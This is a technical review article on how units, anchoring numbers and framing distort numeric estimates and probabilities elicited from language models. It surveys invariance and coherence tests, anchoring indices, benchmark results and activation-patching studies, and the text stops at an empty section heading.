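# How units, anchors and framing distort numeric estimates elicited from language models

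## What it means for an elicited number to be distorted

Language models can answer a question with a number, such as the weight of a pelican, the probability of a recession or a rating of their own confidence. Elicitation is the procedure that produces this number, including the question, the unit, the scale for the reply, any examples and the format of the answer. An elicited number is distorted when it depends on a part of that procedure that has no bearing on the quantity being estimated. Psychologists have documented such distortions in people since the 1970s, mostly under the names anchoring (a pull towards a number seen beforehand) and framing (an effect of describing the same facts differently). Tests on language models borrow heavily from that work, including its measures.

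Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in a given range, with each question in a separate session. In one of the more extreme cases, the model gave a probability of 0.8167 for a return within one standard deviation of zero. For the lower and upper halves of that range it gave 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833. The halves should add up to the probability for the full range, so at least one of the three answers is wrong, though nobody could know which on the day of the question.

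A reader can work out an arithmetic problem and discard a wrong answer, but can't check a forecast until the outcome is known, and by then someone may have acted on it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) objects to forecasting systems that take each question independently, on the grounds that forecasts are useful because they inform decisions, and it is unclear how a decision-maker should reconcile two that conflict.

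The conflict itself, however, can be measured before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar treat each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor buys the two half-ranges for 0.7833 in total and sells the whole range for 0.8167. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 0.0334, or about 0.011 per unit staked across the three bets. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if the stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Because the calculation needs no outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to stock returns up to ten years ahead. Coherence is a modest requirement, though, and they point out that even a forecaster who is certain that every stock will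 rise by 150% meets it.

### How a model produces a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. The model generates numbers the same way, often digit by digit, with the leading digit, which largely determines the answer's size, coming first. In an experiment in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), a model adding 24 and 13 first predicted "3", the leading digit of 37. When the experimenters shortened the time that the tokens of "13" occupy in a continuous version of the input, the prediction changed to "2", as though the second number had only one digit.

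Every token in the prompt can affect these probabilities, including the name of the unit, a sample answer or a stray number in an earlier sentence. A model may not settle on a quantity before expressing it in the requested unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close in size, and the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units together predicted the models' preferences. The researchers conclude that a set of rough rules explains this behaviour better than exact conversion to a common scale does. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The final digits also depend on that reasoning, which can include an explicit conversion but can also repeat an irrelevant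 number.

If a model writes "70%" when asked about the chance of rain, that is a verbalized estimate. The model also assigned a probability to the token "70" itself, perhaps 0.4, with the remainder spread over "60", "75" and other values. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, treat the two as separate measurements, a distinction that is necessary for reading this literature. Token probabilities can show an anchor's effect even when the written answer stays the same. For example, if an anchor lowers the probability of "70" from 0.4 to 0.3 and "70" remains the most likely token, a model that always writes its most likely token will still write "70%". *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) relies on this kind of measurement. In six open-source models, numbers in the prompt mostly shifted the distribution over candidate answers towards themselves, by amounts that varied considerably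 between models.

The number a model gives also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it answers a request for a probability with a number that would plausibly follow that request in a document. Instruction tuning trains the model further to follow instructions and changes its token probabilities, so a result for one kind of model may not hold for the other. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which anchoring depended on this later training and on confidence. Models that were confidently wrong could resist an anchor, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

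### The invariance test

Suppose that someone changes a question in a way that carries no information about the quantity, for instance by restating metres as centimetres. After conversion, the answer should be the same as before. If f(q) is the answer to question q, T is the change and C converts the new answer back to the original terms, the requirement is

C(f(T(q))) = f(q).

For a change of unit, C is multiplication by a constant. For a question about the opposite event, C subtracts the answer from 1.

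*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark of 3,600 word problems with exact answers, rewritten with fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give their total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 multiplied correctly but answered "3630 meters", which is 100 times too large. The benchmark scores correctness and invariance separately because a model could give the same wrong value in every version, though this almost never happened. The five open-weight systems solved 97% to 99.6% of the problems in their standard wording, but gave the same value across all versions of a problem only 85% to 98% of the time.

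The benchmark also shows that a faulty conversion step can look like a model failure. Atta-Duncan's original scoring program did not accept answers in the form "1.494 x 10^4", and it scored GPT-OSS-20B at 1.7% on the problems in scientific notation. When that form was accepted, the score was 98.8%.

Imel and Qi apply the test to probabilities. They asked small models how likely a claim was, given some earlier opinions expressed as probabilities, and then asked about the opposite claim with each of those probabilities reversed, so that 0.8 became 0.2. The two answers should add up to 1, but Qwen3-4B's added up to 1.18 on average. Ordinary sensitivity to wording does not explain the excess, because on problems with exactly two possible outcomes, the discrepancy was two to ten times larger than the change from a paraphrase. All three models have only three or four billion parameters, so they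 are a poor guide to the largest systems. A perfect score would also be weak evidence of good estimates, since a model that always answers 0.5 would get one.

### When a shift is a reasonable reading of the question

The test assumes that the change carries no information, but in ordinary conversation such changes often do. People choose their words, units and examples for reasons, so a listener can infer something from the choice. Psychologists have commonly taken framing effects as evidence of incoherent judgement, according to the reference entry *Framing Effects*. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that this conclusion requires the descriptions to be information equivalent as well as logically equivalent. Descriptions are information equivalent only when a listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them.

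The standard example is minced beef, which people rate more favourably when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The older explanation is that the word "lean" has more pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative, in which "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" implies that it is usually less fatty. On this account, a shopper who picks up on the implication learns how the product compares with most beef.

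Response scales can inform respondents in the same way. In two experiments with 132 adults and 79 employees, *Response scales* compared reports of daily television viewing on two sets of options. One set ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". People who saw the lower options reported less viewing and also gave lower estimates for the average viewer. Someone who doesn't track their viewing might reasonably assume that the middle of the scale is a typical amount. If the researcher chose the scale arbitrarily, this reasonable inference biases the data, and the fault lies with the elicitation rather than the respondent.

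One way to separate distortion from reasonable use of a number is to tell the model where the number came from. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models identical numbers, described either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. Shifting an estimate towards the random number is an error, but a sensible respondent would shift towards the reliable figure. If it already knew the answer, it could reasonably ignore that figure too.

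A second way to detect distortion is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which can be done without deciding what counts as information. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant or nearly irrelevant notes to their stock questions. In one, the requester mentioned that a phone battery was at 70%; in another, the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but added "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The gut feeling arguably deserves a little weight and the battery none. But while new information can justify different answers, the probabilities of overlapping events must still fit together, and GPT-OSS-120B's answers did so less well with either note than without.

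### The 1974 experiment and the anchoring index

The best-known example of an uninformative anchor comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65 in front of each participant. The participant first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel's number had no bearing on the answer, so the 20-point difference is an error. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce it.

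Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring, but the effect is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect is smaller or absent when the number is random, as it was with the wheel, or when people merely happen to see it. In *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021) showed people either 150 or 25 and then asked for the average weight of Czechs. The median answers were 68 kg and 65 kg, a difference well within chance, and a repetition found no reliable difference either. Much of the effect seems to come from asking people to compare the number with the quantity, as Tversky and Kahneman did.

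To compare experiments one needs a common measure. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchors. They then set the low and high anchors for other participants at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The anchoring index that descends from their work is

(median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

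An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the answers were as far apart as the anchors. The wheel-of-fortune experiment gives an index of 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range for people at about 0.4 to 0.6.

For quantities without an upper limit, Jhang replaces each number with its natural logarithm, so that the index compares ratios:

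ln(answer after high anchor ÷ answer after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor).

In an invented case, the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 66.7 (the truth multiplied and divided by 1.5), and the answers are 110 and 95. The logarithmic index is ln(110/95) ÷ ln(2.25) = 0.147 ÷ 0.811, or about 0.18. The plain index is 15 ÷ 83.3, also about 0.18. The two versions diverge when the anchors are further apart, as in the second invented case in the table. The answers there are half and double the truth, but the plain index makes the effect look slight because the high anchor largely determines the denominator.

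| Case | Anchors | Answers | Plain index | Logarithmic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune, 1974 | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Invented, truth 100 | 66.7 and 150 | 95 and 110 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invented, truth 100 | 10 and 1,000 | 50 and 200 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The index combines the pull of both anchors, and only an answer given without an anchor can separate them. If that answer were 100 in the first invented case, the high anchor would have pulled almost twice as hard as the low one (0.24 against 0.13 on the logarithmic scale). An index near 0 may also mean only that the model knew the answer. For this reason, after a preliminary screening for known answers, Jhang downgraded the anchoring results for GPT-6.1 Sol and for two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash to descriptive results. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index on each question, so a shift away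 from the anchor counts the same as a shift towards it. Chance differences therefore don't cancel out, and the average is above 0 even for a model that anchors don't affect.

### Systematic shift, random variation and calibration

Because a model usually samples its tokens, the same prompt can yield different numbers on different runs. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) measured this variation in a forecasting system that ran five times on each of 50 prediction-market questions. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 0.041 across questions. For a forecaster that noisy, a gap of 0.03 between two single answers, like the one in the stock example, could easily arise by chance.

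A systematic shift is a difference that remains between the averages of many runs. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled 100 answers for each anchor and tested whether the two groups differed. Averaging can also show that an apparent inconsistency was only noise. Imel and Qi describe a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random, with equal chances, both to a question and to its opposite. Its average answers add up to exactly 1, but the sum of a single pair differs from 1 by 0.3 on average. Such noise explains little of the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found in GPT-OSS-120B. They asked every question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, and averaging made the forecasts only modestly more coherent.

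A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events to which it gives a 70% probability, about 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A model can be well calibrated under two wordings of a question and still give different probabilities for the same events. Suppose 30 of 100 events will happen. Under one wording, the model gives each event 30%. Under another, it gives 10% to 50 of the events, of which 5 happen, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 happen. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they differ by 20 percentage points on every event. A calibration score from one wording therefore cannot show that the wording made no difference.

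In practice, models with more coherent forecasts also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The guaranteed betting profit varied by a factor of about 100, while the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, so a consistency check gives at least some indication, before the outcomes are known, of which models forecast better.

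## Irrelevant and informative numbers placed before a question

An experimenter can introduce an anchor by asking whether the quantity is higher or lower than a given number, as Tversky and Kahneman did, by mentioning the number in passing, or by offering it as evidence. Early experiments on language models did not always distinguish these cases, so some of their results are hard to interpret.

### The first tests and the SynAnchors questions

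In an early study, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun gave models hints worded as facts or as expert opinions. According to Jhang, the anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models, even when they were prompted to ignore the hint or to reason step by step. The study is now mainly of historical interest because those models are several generations old, and because an expert's opinion is evidence that a model has good reason to follow when it does not know the answer.

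Huang and colleagues looked for questions that models could not answer from memory. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted candidates from a few examples. Human reviewers kept the questions that common models could not answer and looked up the true values. The resulting dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions for a comparison test and 40 for a test with stray numbers. In the comparison test, for example, a model first says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, answering only "Higher" or "Lower", and then gives the number of fjords in the same conversation. In the stray-number test, a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes just before a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms. The prompt asked for a short answer and did not allow a refusal.

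The comparison test has a high and a low anchor for each question, so the researchers could calculate an anchoring index. They counted a question as anchored if the index exceeded 0.4 and the difference between the two groups of answers was statistically significant. The stray-number test has only one anchor per question, so they compared answers with and without the anchor and averaged the size of the relative change. A move from 8 kg to either 10 kg or 6 kg counts as 0.25. They counted a question as anchored if this average exceeded 0.2 and the difference was statistically significant. The table gives results for seven of the eleven models.

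| Model | Comparison: index | Comparison: questions anchored | Stray number: relative change | Stray number: questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 0.62 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 0.23 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 0.27 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 0.16 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 0.11 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 0.11 | 15% |
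| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 0.08 | 5% |

Comparison anchors affected all eleven models, though the larger ones were mostly less susceptible. Stray numbers had much less effect than comparisons did, which matches the evidence on people. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the lowest shares of anchored questions over both tests, at 25% and 22%, but GPT-4o was close behind at 27%. The reasoning models also differ from GPT-4o in size and training, so these results do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

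The stray-number figures may overstate anchoring because the relative change ignores direction, as does the researchers' version of the anchoring index. Random variation between runs therefore raises it even if the slot machine has no influence. The significance test reduces this problem for the count of anchored questions, but not for the average. The high values for the smallest models may partly reflect erratic answers.

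Some of the comparison questions have a different weakness, which is that they have no factual answer. Jhang checked the 60 questions for reuse and found 24 unsuitable, 19 of them for this reason. Those 19 asked about matters such as personal preferences, bargaining or pay. If someone asks whether a fair salary is higher or lower than some figure, the figure may be the best available clue to what the questioner considers normal, and nothing in the prompt marks it as arbitrary. A high index on such a question may come from a reasonable guess about the questioner, like those Sher and McKenzie describe for framing.

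Models' training data includes descriptions of famous anchoring experiments, so a model could reproduce the published result for the question about African countries in the United Nations from memory, without any general tendency to anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore used alternative questions and different pairs of anchors. The effect still appeared, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of it.

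### Certainty and accuracy

The SynAnchors results don't explain why a number changes some answers and not others. The number may have less effect when the model can answer correctly without it, or when the model has high confidence in its answer, whether or not that answer is right. Owusu and Feldman (2026) compare these explanations in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*.

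The study used 50 factual questions drawn at random from a collection of human anchoring studies, which also supplied the anchors. It tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. The distilled models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger system. All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

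Each question appeared in three versions. For example, one version asked only how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, and the other two put "The slot machine stopped on 64" or "The slot machine stopped on 79" before the same question. The researchers computed the probability each model assigned to nine candidate answers, rather than having it write an answer. For Gandhi, the candidates ranged from 64 to 79. The researchers then rescaled the nine probabilities to add up to 1. They defined certainty as the highest of these probabilities when there was no anchor, and measured accuracy by the distance between the true value and the probability-weighted average of the candidates.

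To measure the anchor's effect, they used the total variation distance between the probabilities without the anchor (P) and with it (Q):

TVD = ½ × the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all candidates y.

For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the candidate answers 70, 74 and 78. After a low anchor, these might shift to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the probability has moved from 78 to 70. A distance of 0 means that the anchor didn't change the probabilities, and a distance of 1 means that the two distributions have no overlap.

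A model's certainty, rather than its accuracy, predicted how well it resisted the anchor. Over all 600 combinations of question, anchor and model, the distance fell by about 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in certainty. Once the analysis included certainty, the size of the model's error had no detectable effect (p = 0.48). The main results held when the researchers extended the test to 99 questions. A model that is confidently wrong about Gandhi's age thus tends to keep its answer, while a model whose estimates are accurate on average but widely spread tends to move. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the one clear exception when each model was analysed separately, as its larger errors also went with larger shifts.

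Part of this relationship follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of one candidate by 2.7. If all nine candidates were equally likely beforehand, that candidate rises from 0.11 to 0.25, and the distance is 0.14. If the model had given 0.9 to a different candidate and spread the rest evenly, the anchored candidate rises from 0.0125 to 0.033, and the distance is only 0.02. A confident model would therefore look about seven times as resistant even if the anchor multiplied the odds by the same factor. This makes little difference to a user who sees only the answer, because the confident model's answer is still harder to change. But it means the result is not evidence of a separate ability to recognise and discard irrelevant numbers.

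The distance also does not capture direction, so Owusu and Feldman checked separately whether the average estimate moved towards the anchor, which it did in 82.5% of cases. Base models followed both kinds of anchor at least 92% of the time. The instruction-tuned models followed high anchors in 78% and 86% of cases, but low ones in only 64% (Llama) and 50% (Qwen). Chance would produce 50%, so low anchors seem to have changed Qwen's estimates without consistently lowering them.

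High anchors also caused larger shifts than low ones, most clearly when certainty was moderate. The estimated difference was positive in all six models and statistically significant in four. Its cause is less clear, because the anchors came from studies on people and were not equally far from the truth. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor of 79 is off by one year and the low anchor of 64 by fourteen. The analysis controls for certainty, accuracy and type of model, but not for that distance. Testing whether models are generally easier to push upwards would require equally distant high and low anchors.

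The paper's title also credits later training with a role, but the evidence for this is more mixed. When the researchers pooled the models, the link between certainty and resistance was weak in the base models and much stronger in the instruction-tuned and distilled ones. They note that the two base models may express confidence on different scales, which would obscure the link in the pooled data. Taken separately, the Llama base model and its instruction-tuned version had almost the same coefficient (−0.055 and −0.053), while in Qwen the coefficient went from −0.023 to −0.084, so the strengthening depends largely on the Qwen pair. The distilled Qwen model had the weakest link, at −0.017, though it descends from a version specialised in mathematics.

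### Random numbers and reliable sources

The slot-machine study used only plainly irrelevant numbers. Jhang tested both irrelevant and informative numbers, on much newer models. The high anchor was the true value multiplied by 1.5 and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5, so the anchors for a 300-metre tower would be 450 and 200. Thirty of the 50 questions came from SynAnchors, and Jhang wrote the other twenty. Each question had five versions: one without an anchor, two that presented the high or low anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and two that presented it as a figure from a reliable reference source. The random-number versions also asked whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor. Jhang gave the model each version in a fresh session, without tools or web search.

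The six configurations were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. When the models answered directly with a single number, the random numbers affected them very differently. Qwen3-8B had a mean logarithmic index of about 0.95. An index of 1 would make the answer after the high anchor 2.25 times the answer after the low one, and 0.95 makes it about 2.15 times. Qwen3-8B therefore came close to repeating numbers that the prompt had attributed to a random generator. GPT-OSS-120B had an index of about 0.04, so its two answers differed by only 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 also had small mean indices.

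Qwen3-8B's value is about twice that of the models of similar size in SynAnchors, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Jhang's anchors lie close to the truth, so an unsure model can accept either as plausible. The particular model also matters, as does the use of logarithms when anchors are far apart. The result at least shows that labelling a number as random is not enough to protect a small model.

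The low values for the larger models need a closer look. Jhang downgraded the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because of a preliminary screening that used ten other questions. Most of these came from SynAnchors, whose reviewers had picked them in 2025 because models did not know the answers. A test that depends on unfamiliar facts can evidently become obsolete within about a year.

Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B passed the screening, so their small indices are somewhat better evidence of resistance. The planned statistical tests found no reliable pull from the random numbers in either model. Jhang had set an index of 0.10, equivalent to answers about 8% apart, as the smallest effect worth attention. The tests do not establish that either model's true index is below 0.10. A model can also pass the screening while knowing many of the answers.

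Jhang measures how much the source matters by subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for supposedly reliable figures. A model that fully adopted the reference source's figures and ignored the random numbers would score 1. A model that treated both alike would score 0, even if it did so by ignoring both and giving the correct answer. The configurations did not respond uniformly to the two descriptions. A high score would show only that a model takes account of where a number comes from, not that its estimates are accurate, because the figures from the "reliable" source are all wrong.

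*AnchorBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, is the closest precedent for this design. Jhang describes it as separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varying how the number enters the prompt. A single score over both kinds of anchor would penalise a model for using the plausible ones as evidence.

### Questions without a known answer

A model that can recall the height of the Eiffel Tower doesn't need an anchor, so a low anchoring index on that question is weak evidence that it resists anchors in general. But models can't recall many of the numbers people want from them, such as next year's inflation rate.

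Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked GPT-OSS-120B identically structured questions about general-knowledge quantities and about invented things, such as made-up commodities. On the general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was 0 in all six conditions. On the invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model essentially returned the anchor. Telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias did not help. When the prompt gave the model no particular personality, the index on invented quantities rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01.

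The zero on general knowledge fits the index of 0.04 that Jhang found for the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The other half of the experiment shows that this near-immunity to anchoring can't be assumed outside familiar facts, which a test of general knowledge alone would have missed.

Bose does not call the result on invented quantities a bias, because the number in the prompt is the only information about a commodity nobody has heard of, and using it may be rational. In 3% to 4% of cases, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger, which a median conceals. The experiment shows that the model relies on the number when it has no other information. It covers only one model and a small set of questions, and it doesn't test questions for which the model has partial knowledge. On such questions, people rely partly on the anchor and partly on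 what they know, and Bose suggests that the model may not combine the two.

Using the median answer could also make a gradual change in the model's probabilities look like a switch. Suppose a model gives the right value on every run without an anchor, but repeats the anchor on 40% of runs when the prompt contains one. The median answer is still the right value, so the index is 0. If the model repeats the anchor on 60% of runs, the median is the anchor and the index jumps to 1. Owusu and Feldman measured the probabilities directly, and in their small models resistance increased with certainty over the whole range of questions.

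Owusu and Feldman's results also call for a correction to the simple account in which knowledge prevents anchoring. A model has no knowledge of an invented commodity and presumably little certainty about it, so Bose's experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Owusu and Feldman's experiment can, and its results point to certainty. If this holds for larger models, a model will not necessarily follow an anchor just because a question has no known answer. Asked whether a minor party will win the next election outright, a model may put nearly all its probability on a very low figure and keep it there despite an anchor. But if it is asked for an inflation rate, its probability may be spread over several values, and a stray "4" could change its answer. Performance on known facts is a poor guide to either case because it does not show how certain the model is of its forecasts.

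The same results imply that a stable forecast can still be inaccurate. Owusu and Feldman suggest using a model's confidence to flag the estimates that an anchor is most likely to change, which is possible before anyone knows the true value. People seem to behave similarly, as Jacowitz and Kahneman found stronger anchoring among less confident participants. But this method would miss any wrong estimate that the model was confident in.

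It is also unclear how to measure certainty in practice. Where token probabilities are unavailable, the obvious substitute is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts cast doubt on this method. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers exactly, which would suggest great certainty, yet the note about the phone battery made its forecasts less coherent. An answer can therefore be perfectly repeatable under one prompt and still depend on an irrelevant detail. This does not refute Owusu and Feldman, because a loss of coherence is not the same as a pull towards 70%.

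*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) also tested anchoring on questions without a factual answer. It used managerial scenarios from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), in which the model estimates a variable by choosing one of eleven percentage options. The anchored version first asks the model to judge the variable against a given number. Kraishan tested seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and the estimates of all seven shifted in the direction of the anchor. The average shift was 0.16 of the length of the scale, or about one and a half options. This figure does not account for the size of the anchor, so it is not an anchoring index.

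Reasoning did not reduce the shift. Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off in two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so these comparisons avoid the differences in size and training that complicate the SynAnchors results. But these models reasoned only briefly, averaging at most 620 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 118 for GPT-5.1, and only five of the scenarios concern anchoring. The objection about the salary question also applies here. Kraishan regards the anchor as irrelevant to the decision, but the prompt doesn't say so, and a manager who asks whether a figure is above or below 60% may well have a reason for mentioning 60%.

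The decisive experiment would show a leading current model a plainly random number, then ask it to estimate a quantity it is unsure about. Jhang used random numbers but asked about facts that the strongest models often knew. Bose and Kraishan asked about uncertain quantities but did not mark the number as arbitrary. Owusu and Feldman used both plainly random numbers and uncertain quantities, but only with small models. The phone-battery note comes closest, but it tested coherence.

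The newest models in these experiments are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all tested in Jhang's study. None of the experiments includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 or the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, so there are no anchoring results for these models, even on known facts.

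## How an anchor changes the model's computation

The competing explanations of anchoring in people predict different results when the anchor, the question or the time available to answer changes. With language models, researchers can also look for the cause directly by altering parts of the model's computation and checking whether the answer changes.

### Explanations of anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust towards a plausible answer, but stop too soon. If so, anchoring should increase when people are less able or willing to keep adjusting. In the preregistered *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, extra mental load strengthened anchoring, but incentives made little or no difference. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people may stop early because they avoid extreme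 answers when uncertain. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* finds no evidence that people move away from the anchor in one direction, and proposes discarding the current version of that model.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler attribute anchoring to selective recall. Someone who has to decide whether a pelican weighs more than 15 kg may think of its huge bill and broad wings, and still have them in mind when giving an estimate. The comparison should have no effect if making the estimate would bring the same facts to mind anyway, and Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found no anchoring in such a case. However, Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate a key result of the theory, and the metastudy's results fit adjustment better than selective recall.

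According to the priming account, a number that someone has just seen comes to mind more easily, whatever it referred to. An unrelated number should then shift an estimate even if the person never compares it with the quantity being estimated. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weak or absent effects from such incidental numbers, which counts against priming as the main cause of anchoring in people.

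Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that the anchor distorts the response scale but leaves the person's idea of the object unchanged. After thinking about 15 pounds, people may feel that an otherwise reasonable 1,000 pounds is too much for a giraffe. On this account, the effect should be brief and limited to one scale. But Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had participants compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on the same scale, and each anchor still influenced the later estimate for its own object. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, found anchoring even when the anchor and the answer were on different scales.

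Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that people adjust too little from an anchor, but that stopping early can be sensible because thinking takes time. Suppose an anchor is 40 units from the best estimate, each step of thought halves the remaining distance, and a step is worth taking only if it removes more than 3 units of error. The first three steps remove 20, 10 and 5 units. The fourth would remove only 2.5, so a rational person stops with 5 units of bias left. If a step must remove more than 6 units, the person stops after two steps with 10 units left. In two experiments in a companion paper by Lieder and colleagues, people adjusted less when time was penalized and more when errors were penalized, whether the anchor was their own or the experimenter's.

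### How patching works

The models in the studies below are transformers, which process a prompt in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token position separately. The intermediate results are lists of numbers called activations.

In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Suppose a model's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the anchor by 4 points when the anchor is absent from the prompt and by 1 point when it is present. If copying one attention head's activation from the anchor-free run into the anchored run raises this margin from 1 point to 2.5, the copy undoes half of the anchor's effect. The shares of the effect that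 different components undo need not add up to 100%, because components can duplicate or depend on one another.

Every patch requires its own run, which becomes expensive when there are very many connections to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output m responds to a small change in an activation a:

estimated change in m = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a,

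where a′ is the activation in the other run. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line. If m = a² and a goes from 0 to 2, the gradient at the starting point is 0, so the estimated change is 0, although the true change is 4. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path. Here that average is 2, which gives the correct answer of 4. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a different remedy, a second-order correction, which takes into account how the gradient itself changes.

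### The layers where an anchor matters

Huang and colleagues applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six comparison questions and four questions with stray numbers, all of which they had already classified as anchored. They ran the model normally and stored its activations. They then ran it again with noise added to selected tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activation for one token at one layer. The closer this brought the next-token probabilities to those of the normal run, the more important they considered that activation.

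The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the answer only in the first half of the model's 32 layers, and not clearly more than the subject of the question did. The model's own earlier reply to the comparison had little effect. Stray numbers had a weaker influence, and it also rarely reached the later layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring in language models is shallow.

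The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. By the middle layers, attention may already have copied the anchor's value to the position where the model produces its answer. Restoring the activation at the anchor's position would then have no effect, even though the value was still influencing the computation elsewhere. The measure also picks up anything the model needs for its answer, not only what pulls that answer towards the anchor.

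### Connections that carry the effect

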